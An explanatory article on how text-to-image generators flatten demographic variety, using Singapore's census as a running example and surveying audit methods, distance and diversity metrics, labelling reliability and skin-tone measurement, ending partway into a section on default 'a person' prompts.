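# Demographic homogenisation in AI-generated images: when one group stands for a diverse population

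## What does it mean for an image generator to flatten a population?

To flatten a population is to reduce its variety to one or a few types of person. Text-to-image generators, such as Midjourney, OpenAI's DALL-E, Google's Imagen and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, turn a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that people make around 34 million images a day with such programs. Many prompts ask for a person without giving the person's ethnicity, gender or age. The generator then supplies those details, and it often supplies much the same ones when someone runs the same prompt many times.

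*This is what AI thinks Singaporeans look and behave like (Photos)*, an article on the Southeast Asian news site Coconuts, gives an example. A Reddit user had asked DALL-E for a Singaporean man and received four pictures of middle-aged Chinese men with collared shirts and receding hairlines. The Coconuts reporter then tried Midjourney. Its Singaporean man wore bright colours with some floral patterning, and its Singaporean woman had her hair in a bun and wore a floral print in the style of the Peranakans, a community descended largely from early Chinese settlers who married locally. The couples were all old. On seeing the pictures for "Singaporean culture", the reporter remarked that the large non-Chinese part of the population had finally appeared. Those pictures also showed girls in kimonos and a boy in a feathered headdress.

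Singapore's resident population, which consists of citizens and permanent residents, was 73.9% Chinese, 13.5% Malay, 9.0% Indian and 3.5% other in June 2025, according to the Singapore Department of Statistics' *Population Trends, 2025* (2025). Citizens alone were 75.5% Chinese, 15.1% Malay, 7.6% Indian and 1.8% other (Malay Mail, 2025). Neither set of figures includes the migrant workers, students and other non-residents who made up 1.98 million of the 6.21 million people in the country in June 2026, according to the Singapore government's *Overall Population* (2026).

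The pictures alone prove very little. If a generator matched the resident shares exactly and drew each picture independently, it would still return four Chinese men out of four about 30% of the time (0.739 to the fourth power). With 20 pictures, the chance of an all-Chinese set falls to about 1 in 400, and with 100 it is less than one in a trillion. Coconuts published only a handful of Midjourney images and no counts, so the case illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it. The reporter also warned of nightmarish faces and fingers, which suggests an early version of the software.

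### From prompt to picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or autoregressive models. To build a diffusion model, developers gather a huge collection of captioned images, add random noise to them, and train a neural network to estimate the noise from the spoiled image and its caption. The trained network can then start from noise alone. A new picture takes four steps:

1. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers that reflect how its words relate to one another and to images.
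2. The program draws a field of random noise, much like the static on an old television.
3. The network estimates which part of the static does not belong in a picture with that description, and the program removes some of it. It repeats this anywhere from a few times to several dozen. A setting known as guidance controls how strongly the process pushes the picture towards the prompt, usually at the cost of variety.
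4. A decoder turns the result into pixels.

Autoregressive models instead build the picture piece by piece, sampling each piece from the likely candidates. Both kinds involve chance, which is why the same prompt gives a different picture each time. Some products also use prompt revision, in which a language model rewrites the prompt before it reaches the generator, often without the user seeing the new wording.

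A prompt can mention a Singaporean without describing the person's appearance, but a photographic portrait of a Singaporean needs a face with a skin tone and an apparent age. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) analysed this mismatch between language and images in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*. A prompt is demographically underspecified when it leaves ethnicity, gender or age for the model to fill in. For example, "a boss" does not specify the boss's gender. Hutchinson and colleagues expected a model to rely on correlations in its training data in such cases, so it might well depict the boss as a man.

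They considered two ways to handle the gap. A generator could keep the picture as vague as the text, for example by showing a stick figure or a person facing away from the viewer, but a stick figure doesn't help anyone who wants a realistic portrait. Or it could return a set of pictures varied enough to cover the possible readings of the prompt. They judged the varied set more workable in general, though this doesn't settle which possibilities belong in it.

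Their proposal also points to the right thing to judge: the default distribution, or the shares of different groups that appear when someone runs the same underspecified prompt many times. One picture of a middle-aged Chinese man is a good answer to a request for a Singaporean man, because many such men exist and nothing in the prompt excludes them, so any problem lies in the distribution. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021), a paper on language software, similarly describes the effects of stereotyping and erasure as more apparent across a distribution than in one instance. The news site Rest of World examined distributions in 2023, when it ran five Midjourney prompts for each of six countries and made 100 images per combination, 3,000 in all.

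There are exceptions. In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) accept that erasure may be visible only in a pattern across outputs, but they urge researchers to look for cases where one output is enough. A single image can be wrong when the prompt settles who should be in it. Kiden and colleagues recount that Google's Gemini responded to requests for Nazi soldiers with images of racially diverse troops, an error that one image was enough to show.

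### Three kinds of flattening

An image generator can show too many people from a majority group and too few from minorities. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave three models 150 prompts that named an occupation, an American place or a surname, and made 100 images for each prompt. They used another AI model to sort the faces by perceived race, the category that a viewer or classifier assigns to a generated face, since the face has no true identity. Imagen 4 Fast, a Google model, over-represented White people on occupation prompts. It also generated a smaller share of Black people than the census records on every prompt where the census share was above 5%, including "A person from Baltimore".

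A visually distinctive minority can also come to represent a whole country. Longreads' *How AI Reduces the World to Stereotypes* (2023), a summary of the Rest of World investigation, describes images of elderly, sage-looking men in turbans and men in sombreros. Most Indians are not elderly men in turbans, so such images greatly overrepresent a minority and leave out the majority. Midjourney's Singaporean woman in Peranakan-style prints may be a milder example. Comparing the images with the four ethnic shares in Singapore's official table would not reveal this, because the table does not list Peranakans separately.

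Another form of flattening is within-group sameness, the degree to which images of one group resemble each other in face, skin tone, dress or setting. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, made 1,000 pictures of each of six racial groups with Stable Diffusion XL and used software to score how similar the faces in each group were. The Middle Eastern faces were the most alike and the White faces the least. In the sample the researchers inspected by eye, every Middle Eastern man had a beard and brown skin. The prompts named the group, so it appeared in the images, but without its variety.

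The first two kinds involve over-representation, which means that a group's share of the images exceeds its share in a stated reference distribution, such as a census. The reference must be stated because the result can depend on it. If 8% of a generator's Singaporeans looked Indian, Indians would be slightly under-represented against the resident figures and slightly over-represented against the citizen figures. The gap between references is larger in Mucher and colleagues' study, where Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo generated many more Asian faces than the US census would imply, but Asians also make up a much larger share of the world population than of the US population.

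A set of images can avoid one kind of flattening and still show another. For example, 100 pictures of Singaporeans could match the official racial shares as closely as whole numbers allow, yet show all the Chinese as the same balding man and all the Malays as the same woman in a headscarf. The audit by Mucher and colleagues found less extreme combinations in real models. The distance in the table runs from 0, where the racial shares in the images and the census are identical, to 1, where they do not overlap.

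| Model | Average distance from US census shares | Average skin lightness in Black-classified images (0 is black, 100 is white) | Average similarity between whole images (higher means more alike) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.452 | 31.5 | 0.614 |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 0.312 | 50.1 | 0.592 |
| Flux Schnell | 0.310 | 48.0 | 0.500 |

Stable Diffusion was the furthest from the census but had the widest range of skin tones, while Imagen was much closer to the census and had the narrowest range. Stable Diffusion's pictures were also the most alike in overall appearance and facial features, so how varied a model seems depends on what is measured. Flux Schnell, from the German company Black Forest Labs, looks best on closeness to the census and variety of appearance, but its Black-classified faces resembled one another more than its overall variety would suggest. In all three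 models, Black-classified images were more alike than those of any other group.

Generated images can also vary in ethnicity while showing people of similar class and looks. When researchers at Örebro University in Sweden asked DALL-E for teenagers doing typical teenage things, the teenagers were always ethnically diverse, but also always happy, attractive and apparently upper-middle class. AlDahoul and colleagues addressed racial shares and facial variety separately, building one modified version of Stable Diffusion to even out the shares and another to make faces within each group less alike.

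### Representational harm and erasure

Calling a skewed set of pictures harmful requires an argument beyond the statistics. Researchers usually distinguish two kinds of harm. An allocative harm occurs when a system deprives people of a job, a loan or some other resource. A representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group badly or fails to portray it. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), which builds on earlier work on image tagging, links representational harm to beliefs about social groups that reproduce unjust hierarchies, and includes both over-exposure and under-exposure. A minority can therefore be harmed by being left out of the pictures or by appearing in all of them as a symbol of the nation.

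Erasure here means the absence or near-absence of a group that belongs to the population depicted. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, call absence a failure to represent and reserve "erasure" for cases where a group appears with the symbols of another, usually dominant, group. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) uses a broader definition that includes statements presenting the members of a group as indistinguishable, which would cover sameness within a group. Defining erasure as absence makes it easier to count. It also separates absence from sameness, which need different remedies, because adding more Middle Eastern men to a set of images does not make them more varied if they all have the same beard.

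Liu and colleagues set out what a person has to show before calling something erasure. They wrote about language systems, but the scheme also applies to images. Suppose that 100 pictures of "a Singaporean" contain no Malay faces. The critic can easily identify the target of the erasure (Malay Singaporeans), the object under examination (the set of 100 pictures), and the base knowledge that the set ought to reflect (who lives in Singapore). It is also easy to name a better alternative, such as a set that includes Malay faces, and to say how the actual set gives Malays less prominence. It is harder to identify a social or historical pattern that the omission repeats and that ought not to be repeated, which the scheme also requires. Liu and colleagues found that existing studies often leave this pattern vague. This is a serious gap, because without the pattern the critic has shown that the pictures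 do not match a population table but has yet to explain why they should.

### Visibility and misrepresentation

Making a missing group visible can correct its erasure but can also exaggerate its difference. Engelmann and Susser draw on the political philosopher Nancy Fraser, who holds that justice requires social arrangements that let people deal with one another as peers. In Fraser's account, a society's cultural norms can deny people that standing by "failing to acknowledge their distinctiveness" or by burdening them with too much "difference". A generator can do either. If Malay Singaporeans never appear in its images, their distinctiveness goes unacknowledged. Making them recognisable to viewers requires some visual signal, and the readiest signals are headscarves and traditional dress, which many Malay Singaporeans do not wear on an ordinary day.

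Showing one group more often also leaves less room for others. If every picture of "an Indian person" shows a turbaned man, a minority becomes highly visible and nearly everyone else in India is left out. Someone who worries that a small or threatened group will disappear from view may accept some of this imbalance. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* is close to this view, since it calls for actual diversity to persist whatever a group's statistical presence. But a viewer who knows little about the country and takes the pictures as a fair sample will get a false idea of who lives there.

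Engelmann and Susser do not think accuracy can settle the matter, because a picture can be accurate and still reinforce low status, and an inaccurate one may not damage anyone's standing. Their own test is whether a portrayal undermines people's ability to take part in society as equals. This seems to fit the harm better than comparing images with census figures. But it does not yield percentages, and they say people have to work out how to apply it through public argument, which leaves open whom a generator should depict in the meantime.

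The conflict is sharper in small sets. A set of four pictures, like the one the Reddit user received, can leave Malays out entirely, but including even one Malay face makes them 25% of the people shown, nearly double their share of Singapore's residents. A rule that put one Chinese, one Malay, one Indian and one other Singaporean in every set of four would include every official category. But Chinese Singaporeans would then be 25% of the people shown, compared with 73.9% of residents, and the "other" category would also be 25%, compared with 3.5% of residents.

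## How is a generated population compared with a real one?

To compare the people in generated images with a real population, an auditor writes a prompt, runs it many times and assigns each pictured person to a group. The auditor then chooses a reference distribution and measures how far the groups' shares in the images differ from it. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes it as common practice to label people with software and compare the results with a stated reference. Each step involves choices, and using a different measure can reverse how two generators rank.

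### Prompts, repetitions and labels

The prompt usually comes from a template with one blank. Mucher and colleagues wrote "A person from" followed by the name of a place, and used similar templates for occupations and surnames. They also asked for a standard ID photo of one person facing the camera against a clean background. A fixed style makes faces easier to label and skin tone easier to measure, but it limits the finding because a generator might draw different people in a street scene.

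Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change the gender balance of the generated people. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested four near-synonymous prompts 400 times each on two commercial generators. Software classified 99.2% of the people that OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew for "a human being" as men, but only 27.5% of those it drew for "someone". An auditor who had used only one of these prompts would have reported a strong default in one direction, based on a large sample of images.

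Mucher and colleagues made 100 pictures per prompt, while Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, made 1,000 for each combination of model and prompt. Wei and colleagues discarded and replaced any picture in which their software could not find a face. With their plain prompt, this removed at most 1.8% of any model's pictures, but it removed 29.1% of the pictures that one Chinese model, Wan2.1, made of a "fearful" person. Several models often drew fearful people with their hands over their faces, and the audit does not include the demographics of those people.

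Each group's share of the generated images can change with the guidance scale, as *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* points out, so an audit at one setting describes only that setting.

People or software label the faces in the generated images, and counting the labels gives the default distribution. Audits often compare this distribution with a census. Others compare it with equal shares for every group, and the survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) criticises the lack of a good justification for this choice. Using a census as more than a description also needs a justification. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "target" only for a distribution that someone has adopted as the standard for a particular use.

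### Distance and evenness

The most common measure of the gap is total variation distance. To calculate it, one takes the difference between the two shares for each group, ignores the minus signs, adds the differences up and halves the total:

TVD = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

Here p₁ is the first group's share of the images and q₁ is its share of the reference population.

In 2020, Singapore's residents, for example, were 74.3% Chinese, 13.5% Malay, 9.0% Indian and 3.2% other, according to the Singapore Department of Statistics. The 2025 shares are almost the same but add up to 99.9% because of rounding. Suppose that a generator's pictures of Singaporeans are 97% Chinese and 1% each Malay, Indian and other. The differences are 22.7, 12.5, 8.0 and 2.2 percentage points, which add up to 45.4. Half of that is 22.7, so the distance is 0.227. This means that 22.7% of the pictures would have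 to show someone from a different group for the shares to match.

Now suppose a second generator gives each of the four groups 25%. The differences are 49.3, 11.5, 16.0 and 21.8 points, and the distance is 0.493. By this measure, the first generator, which draws almost only Chinese people, is less than half as far from Singapore's population as the second.

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a set spreads over the groups, without any reference population:

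H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when everyone belongs to one group. With four groups, it reaches its maximum of 2 when the shares are equal. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of groups, which is easier to picture. A set with an effective number of 2 is as varied as one split evenly between two groups.

| Set | Shares (Chinese, Malay, Indian, other) | Distance from 2020 residents | Entropy in bits | Effective number of groups |
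|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore residents, 2020 | 74.3, 13.5, 9.0, 3.2 | 0 | 1.18 | 2.3 |
| Flattened set | 97, 1, 1, 1 | 0.227 | 0.24 | 1.2 |
| Equal shares | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.493 | 2.00 | 4.0 |

The flattened set ranks above equal shares by total variation distance but below them by entropy, and both calculations are correct. Chinese people make up about three quarters of Singapore's residents, so a set showing only Chinese people, with no Malays, Indians or others, would still be only 0.257 from the official shares. Replacing only the Malays with Chinese people would give a distance of 0.135. Total variation distance is therefore a poor way to detect the erasure of minorities in a country with a large majority.

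Entropy has a different weakness because it ignores which group has which share. If a generator swapped the Chinese and Malay shares, so that 74.3% of its Singaporeans were Malay and 13.5% Chinese, the entropy would still be 1.18 bits, although the distance would be 0.608. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) found similar cases in *DefaultShift*, which studied how the colours of objects such as cars change when a faster image model replaces a slower one. In 67 of 1,152 comparisons, entropy changed by no more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the distance between the two sets of colours was at least 0.30.

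Some other measures are more sensitive to missing groups. Wei and colleagues also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which multiplies each group's real share by the logarithm of its real share divided by its generated share, then sums the results. For Singapore, it is 0.56 bits for the flattened set and 0.82 for equal shares, so the flattened set still scores better. But if Malays, Indians and others each appeared only once in 1,000 pictures, the divergence would rise to 1.38, and if any of these groups disappeared, it would be infinite. The metric in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) is instead the largest deviation for any group in a chosen collection, including combinations such as older Malay women.

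Comparing each group's generated share with its real share shows what kind of error each generator makes, and no single number can replace those shares. The flattened set shows Malays at about 7% of their real share. The equal set shows them at 185% of their real share and the Chinese at about a third of theirs.

### Similarity between images

Auditors usually compare image embeddings to detect sameness within a group, which neither distance nor entropy can detect. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network calculates from an image. The network is trained to give similar lists to images with similar content.

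Each list can be pictured as an arrow from a common starting point. The cosine similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average pairwise similarity of a set is the mean cosine similarity of all its pairs of images (4,950 pairs for a set of 100).

Whether two images count as similar depends on the network used to compare them. Mucher and colleagues used two networks. One, a version of CLIP, learned to match images with captions and responds to the whole picture, including its style and composition. The other, from the InsightFace project, responds to facial features. The faces that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo generated for "A person from Oakland" and "A person from Queens" had a high facial similarity, 0.838, even though the prompts named places on opposite sides of the United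 States.

Asking for ID photos makes all the pictures more alike, so the raw similarity averages mean little on their own. Mucher and colleagues therefore also calculated a homogeneity gap, which is the average similarity within a group minus the average similarity between that group and the others. A positive gap means members of the group resemble one another more than they resemble members of other groups.

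People of the same perceived race share physical features, so some gap is expected. A large gap could also come from the measuring network, which may separate faces poorly if its training data included few like them. Running real photographs of each group through the same network would show how much of the gap the generator added.

### An audit against the US census

Mucher and colleagues chose occupations, places and surnames for their prompts partly for legal reasons. They were thinking of public bodies such as schools, and American law restricts what such bodies can do about race. The US Supreme Court has called racial balancing, or adjusting an institution's racial make-up to mirror the surrounding community, "patently unconstitutional". If a public body required AI companies to meet demographic quotas, a court might also regard this as compelled speech.

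The audit instead uses proxies, which are neutral-looking facts that correlate with race. American courts and agencies already accept such evidence. For example, bias against "ethnic" names can indicate illegal discrimination in hiring, and refusing mortgages in certain neighbourhoods can indicate it in lending. Mucher and colleagues also distinguish classifying people to investigate discrimination, as in the yearly bias audits New York City requires for automated hiring tools, from classifying them to hand out benefits. They compare publishing an audit's measurements to disclosing facts, which courts treat more leniently than an order to express an opinion.

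This argument is reasonable, but none of the cases Mucher and colleagues cite involves an image generator. The cases concern such things as university admissions, loans, voting districts and online platforms. Mucher and colleagues say only that such audits are "arguably" permissible.

For each type of proxy, the researchers picked 50 examples from the occupations, places and surnames in which each racial group was most represented. This produced 45,000 images in all. The table gives the average total variation distance between the images and the matching US census data.

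| Model | Places | Occupations | Surnames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 0.299 | 0.330 | 0.302 |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 0.325 | 0.313 | 0.299 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.523 |

Stable Diffusion was the furthest from the census on all three types of prompt, and the other two models were practically tied. Flux's overall average distance was 0.310, with a published 95% interval of 0.309 to 0.320. This narrow interval seems to cover only the randomness of the pictures, with the prompts held fixed. The distances varied so much from prompt to prompt (a standard deviation of 0.174) that a new sample of 150 prompts could easily move the average by 0.03.

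The models' accuracy varied most between individual surnames, which the averages don't show. For "Schmidt", "Chen" and "Kim", names with a clear link to one national origin, every model came within 0.1 of the census. The models did much worse with names that are more common among Black Americans. For example, all of them drew too few Black people for the surname "Charles".

When prompted for "a person from Baltimore", Imagen drew far too many White people for a majority-Black city, while the other two models did not. Imagen also over-represented White people by 20% on occupation prompts. Stable Diffusion made other errors, such as drawing too many Asian people as chief executives and actors and too few as nail technicians.

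A low distance doesn't always mean that the images are diverse. The three models' distances for "software developer" added up to only 0.25, because the images contained few Black and Hispanic people, as does the profession. Mucher and colleagues don't recommend the census as a target, and they note that even accurate images can reinforce a history of exclusion.

In within-group sameness, Flux had the largest homogeneity gap for Black faces, at 0.110. Imagen's pictures for the surnames Nguyen, Kim and Tran had gaps above 0.21. In Imagen and Stable Diffusion, images classified as Asian had larger gaps on the whole-image network than on the facial one. Mucher and colleagues interpret this as sameness of style more than of face, but that interpretation is uncertain because the two networks may not use the same scale.

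Imagen's darkest-skinned faces also resembled one another far more than its medium-toned ones, with an average facial similarity of 0.405 against 0.183. But Imagen produced only 40 faces that dark, and only 172 people whom the classifier labelled Black, so it is hard to say how varied its dark-skinned people are.

The audit has two further limits. The prompts over-sample names, jobs and places with strong links to a racial group, so the averages don't describe what an ordinary American prompt would produce. Mucher and colleagues also saved money by testing fast, cheap versions of each model. Yin and colleagues found that such versions can have different defaults from slower ones: after a correction for chance, the colours of objects from Flux Schnell differed by 0.203 from those of the slower Flux model. They measured colours, not people, but there is no obvious reason why faces would not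 differ too.

### How reliable are the racial labels?

All these distances depend on how the pictures are labelled. Mucher and colleagues gave each picture to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, which had to choose one of White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other. Two members of the team then labelled a random sample of 300 pictures themselves.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers, corrected for matches that occur by chance. Two people who labelled faces at random in proportion to Singapore's group shares would still agree 58% of the time. Kappa is 0 for agreement at that chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.786 between the two humans and averaged 0.715 between each human and Gemini. For the Hispanic category alone, agreement among all three was only 0.463 on a related scale.

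Most disagreements about Hispanic faces (59%) were over whether the person was White, and another 33% were over whether they were Asian. Gemini tended to label people Hispanic where the human labellers chose White. This makes the audit's finding that Imagen over-represents Hispanic people on place prompts doubtful. It also suggests that human labellers would have found an even larger excess of White people in Imagen's pictures.

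Labelling errors can't explain all the differences between models. If 5 pictures in every 100 have the wrong label, the distance can change by at most 0.05. Errors of that size could easily reverse the order of Flux and Imagen, whose distances differ by 0.002. Closing the gap of 0.14 between Stable Diffusion and Imagen would take wrong labels on about 14 pictures in 100, with every error narrowing the gap.

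The humans' disagreement with each other probably matters more than Gemini's mistakes. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to label people in a collection of 400 million captioned web images, and asked two people to check 648 of them. The kappa for race was 0.654 between the two people and averaged 0.638 between the people and the classifier. The classifier therefore agreed with a person almost as well as another person did, and a better classifier can't do much about the remaining disagreement. The people and the classifier had trouble with the same distinctions, especially between East Asian and Southeast Asian faces and among White, Latino and Middle Eastern ones.

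Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed 19 volunteers 300 generated faces from prompts that named a race. The volunteers recognised 96% of the Asian faces, 97% of the Black faces and 89% of the White faces. But they called Middle Eastern faces Indian more often than Middle Eastern, and they split the Latino faces almost evenly between Latino and Middle Eastern. Wei and colleagues therefore merged Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern people into one category, "Others". This made the labels more reliable, but they could no longer detect, for example, the erasure of Indians if enough Latinos appeared in their place.

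*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. In its tests, CLIP and FairFace, a widely used face classifier, were 95–96% accurate on race, and a third program, DeepFace, was 88% accurate. But the prompts named one of four racial groups, and a generator given a named group is likely to produce a recognisable type. Faces are harder to label when the prompt leaves race open. In *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026), a study of OpenAI's video generator Sora 2, agreement on race reached a kappa of only 0.53. The researchers dropped race from their analysis and suggested that agreement was low because many figures looked biracial or ethnically ambiguous. High accuracy on named groups is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on images whose prompts leave race open, which matter most in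 an audit of a generator's defaults.

The comparison also depends on the choice of classifier. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) tested six models of a newer type that describe images by filling in masked text. The models' accuracy was almost zero for some racial groups.

In a country with a large majority, even a small classifier error rate can hide the fact that a minority is missing from the generated images. Suppose that a classifier labels 5% of Chinese faces as Malay, an expected kind of mistake given the confusion between East and Southeast Asian faces. If every person in a set of 1,000 pictures looked Chinese, the audit would still report 50 Malays. If the set matched Singapore's real shares, the audit would count 37 Chinese people as Malay in addition to the 135 actual Malays, inflating the Malay share by more than a quarter.

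Letting labellers decline to assign a group is a partial remedy. The human annotators in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) could choose "Other" or "Can't answer", and the study used the majority vote of three people. But if an auditor leaves out the unclear faces, the remaining shares describe only people who look typical of some group. These labels also don't record whether a person's clothes or surroundings look right, which members of the community are better placed to judge.

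### Skin tone as an alternative

Some auditors measure skin tone instead of race, or measure both. The older standard is the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick designed it to record how skin reacts to sunlight, and it separates light tones more finely than dark ones. The Monk Skin Tone scale, by the sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten steps and covers darker skin better. A third scale, PERLA, has eleven steps and runs from dark to light.

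Researchers can also measure skin colour directly instead of matching it to a step on a scale. CIELAB describes every visible colour with three numbers: lightness from 0 to 100, a position between green and red, and a position between blue and yellow. Its designers spaced the colours so that pairs the same distance apart look about equally different. Mucher and colleagues chose CIELAB after finding that neighbouring steps on the Monk scale were hard to tell apart by colour sampling. They used software to find the skin in each picture, averaged its colour and converted the average to CIELAB.

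Lighting changes the colour of skin in a picture, which is a problem for all of these methods. Balestri tried to correct for it by using the brightest part of the background as an estimate of white, and by excluding the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips. But the measurement still included the cheeks, and therefore any blush on them. The women pictured often wore visible make-up, which made their measured skin tone darker, so part of the apparent link between gender and skin tone may come from cosmetics.

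The Monk scale's reference colours are open to question. *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026) notes that they come from uncalibrated lighting, and reports mismatches between the tones its 45 participants chose for themselves and the tones software calculated.

Skin tone is even harder to classify in everyday photographs. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) report that existing methods do no better than random guessing outside controlled conditions. Their own model, developed alongside a collection of more than 42,000 images with Monk labels, scored 90% on a weighted measure that accepts an answer one step off. That is a big improvement, but up to three of the ten tones can count as correct for each image.

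Errors may also be largest for the darkest faces, where accuracy matters most. *True to Tone?* (2026) tested methods for copying skin colour from photographs to virtual characters and found consistently larger errors for darker skin. If this holds for generated faces too, the darkest faces, which are the rarest in many audits, are also the hardest to measure.

Measuring skin tone can show differences between generators that racial labels don't. In Balestri's audit, software labelled as White about 96% of the people generated by Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and about 97% of those generated by GPT Image 1.5. But Gemini's average Monk skin tone score was between 4.2 and 5.1, depending on the prompt, while GPT's was around 3.5.

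Mucher and colleagues found that people classified as Black tended to have lighter skin when the prompt named an occupation than when it named a place or surname, most noticeably in Flux. Skin tone had no statistically significant link to the occupation's typical earnings. The measurements of race and skin tone are not fully independent, however. The classifier labelled most faces with a lightness below 40 as Black, so it may have relied on skin tone.

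The Singapore comparison cannot use skin tone in place of ethnicity, because Chinese, Malay and Indian Singaporeans overlap in skin tone and the official table doesn't record skin tone.

### Categories that change at the border

A census doesn't record what people look like. A Singaporean with one Chinese and one Indian parent is counted in only one of the four official groups, and a passer-by might place them in a different one. Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, argue that racial categories are political and unstable, and that states help to create them. On their account, racial statistics don't provide a stable "ground truth" for checking a face.

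Racial categories also differ between countries. Brazil's census counts people of brown or mixed colour as *parda*, alongside white, black, yellow and indigenous. South Africa counts "Coloured" people, many of whom have mixed ancestry, separately from Black Africans. A classifier with American labels has neither category. It might sort images of Brazilians into Black, White and Hispanic, and an auditor would have to decide which of these labels to count as *parda* before calculating any distance. The result would depend partly on that decision.

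Even the American categories need some adjustment. The US census treats Hispanic origin as an ethnicity, so a Hispanic person can be of any race. Mucher and colleagues treated it as a separate racial category, and put Native Americans and Pacific Islanders into "Other".

Comparison is harder at the scale of the world because no global census of race exists. Wei and colleagues instead used United Nations population figures and assigned each country's population to one racial group. They counted people in sub-Saharan Africa as Black and people in eastern and south-eastern Asia as Asian, then used national statistics to refine the estimates for some multiracial countries, such as the United States and Canada. This method may be adequate for the whole world, but it would fail for a single diverse country. If all Singaporeans counted as Asian, a set of pictures showing only Chinese people would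 have a distance of 0 from Singapore's real population.

*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) argues that it would be a grave error to replace official racial categories with clusters of faces that software groups by appearance. Race affects people's lives because societies sort people by it, so clusters that ignore this would miss the inequality that the audit is supposed to find. People would probably treat the clusters as races anyway.

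The comparison also depends on who is included in the reference population. The citizen shares in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data for Malays granted permanent residency and citizenship* (2026) are only about 0.03 from the resident shares for the same year, so switching between them can't change a distance by more than that. Including non-residents, who are missing from both sets of shares, could have a much larger effect, since they make up about 32% of everyone in the country, based on figures in *Overall Population*. If their ethnic make-up had almost no overlap with that of residents, which is the extreme case, the shares for everyone in Singapore would be about 0.3 from the official ones, a greater distance than that of the flattened set.

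### How many pictures are enough?

Chance alone can make an unbiased generator look biased, because a small sample almost never exactly matches the proportions it is drawn from. Suppose a generator draws Singaporeans independently, with probabilities that match the official proportions, and every picture is labelled correctly. Its true distance from those proportions is 0, but the measured distance would average about 0.25 with 4 pictures, 0.11 with 20, 0.05 with 100 and 0.016 with 1,000.

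The generator that draws 97% Chinese people would also average about 0.25 with 4 pictures, so this measure cannot distinguish a perfect generator from a severely homogenising one with so few pictures. With 100 pictures the difference is clear, because the perfect generator would average about 0.05 and the homogenising one about 0.23.

The inflation in the measured distance grows with the number of categories, and is larger when both sides of the comparison are samples. Yin and colleagues simulated pairs of generators with identical defaults and drew 64 labels from each. The raw distance averaged 0.197, although the true distance was 0. To correct for this, they repeatedly drew two random samples from one generator's results and subtracted the average distance between them from the raw distance. This cut the average error to 0.008.

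The corrected score was good for ranking models but unreliable for testing whether any difference existed, because it detected a difference in 56% of the simulations that had none. A different method reduced this error rate to about 5%. It uses half of the pictures to find which categories went up or down and the other half to measure by how much, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. Chance differences in one half are unlikely to recur in the other, so they mostly cancel out.

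This problem affects large distances less. Mucher and colleagues' averages of 0.31 to 0.45, with 100 pictures per prompt, are far too large to be due to chance. With 1,000 pictures per condition, almost all of Wei and colleagues' distances had a 95% interval less than 0.03 wide.

A claim that a generator erases a group needs its own check, because the group can be missing from a sample by chance. A generator that matched Singapore's population perfectly would still produce no Malays in about 5% of sets of 20 images of Singaporeans. In sets of 100, this would almost never happen, but the much smaller "other" group would still be absent about 4% of the time. Even if a set of 100 images contains no Malays, they might still appear in up to about 3% of the generator's images overall. An auditor could then say with confidence that the generator under-represents Malays, but would need many more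 images to show that it never depicts them.

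## Whom do image generators draw when the prompt names no place?

When a prompt such as "a person" or "a doctor" names neither a place nor an ethnicity, most of the generators that researchers have tested usually draw a young adult whom software labels White. The person's gender varies greatly between products, and at least one Chinese model draws mostly Asian faces. There is no obvious population to compare these images with, because "a person" could be anyone on Earth.

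### "A person" on two commercial generators

Balestri gave two image generators the prompts "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", adding "photorealistic" to each to discourage cartoons. Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available on 28 January 2026, each made 400 pictures per prompt, for a total of 3,200 people. DeepFace labelled 96.4% of them White.

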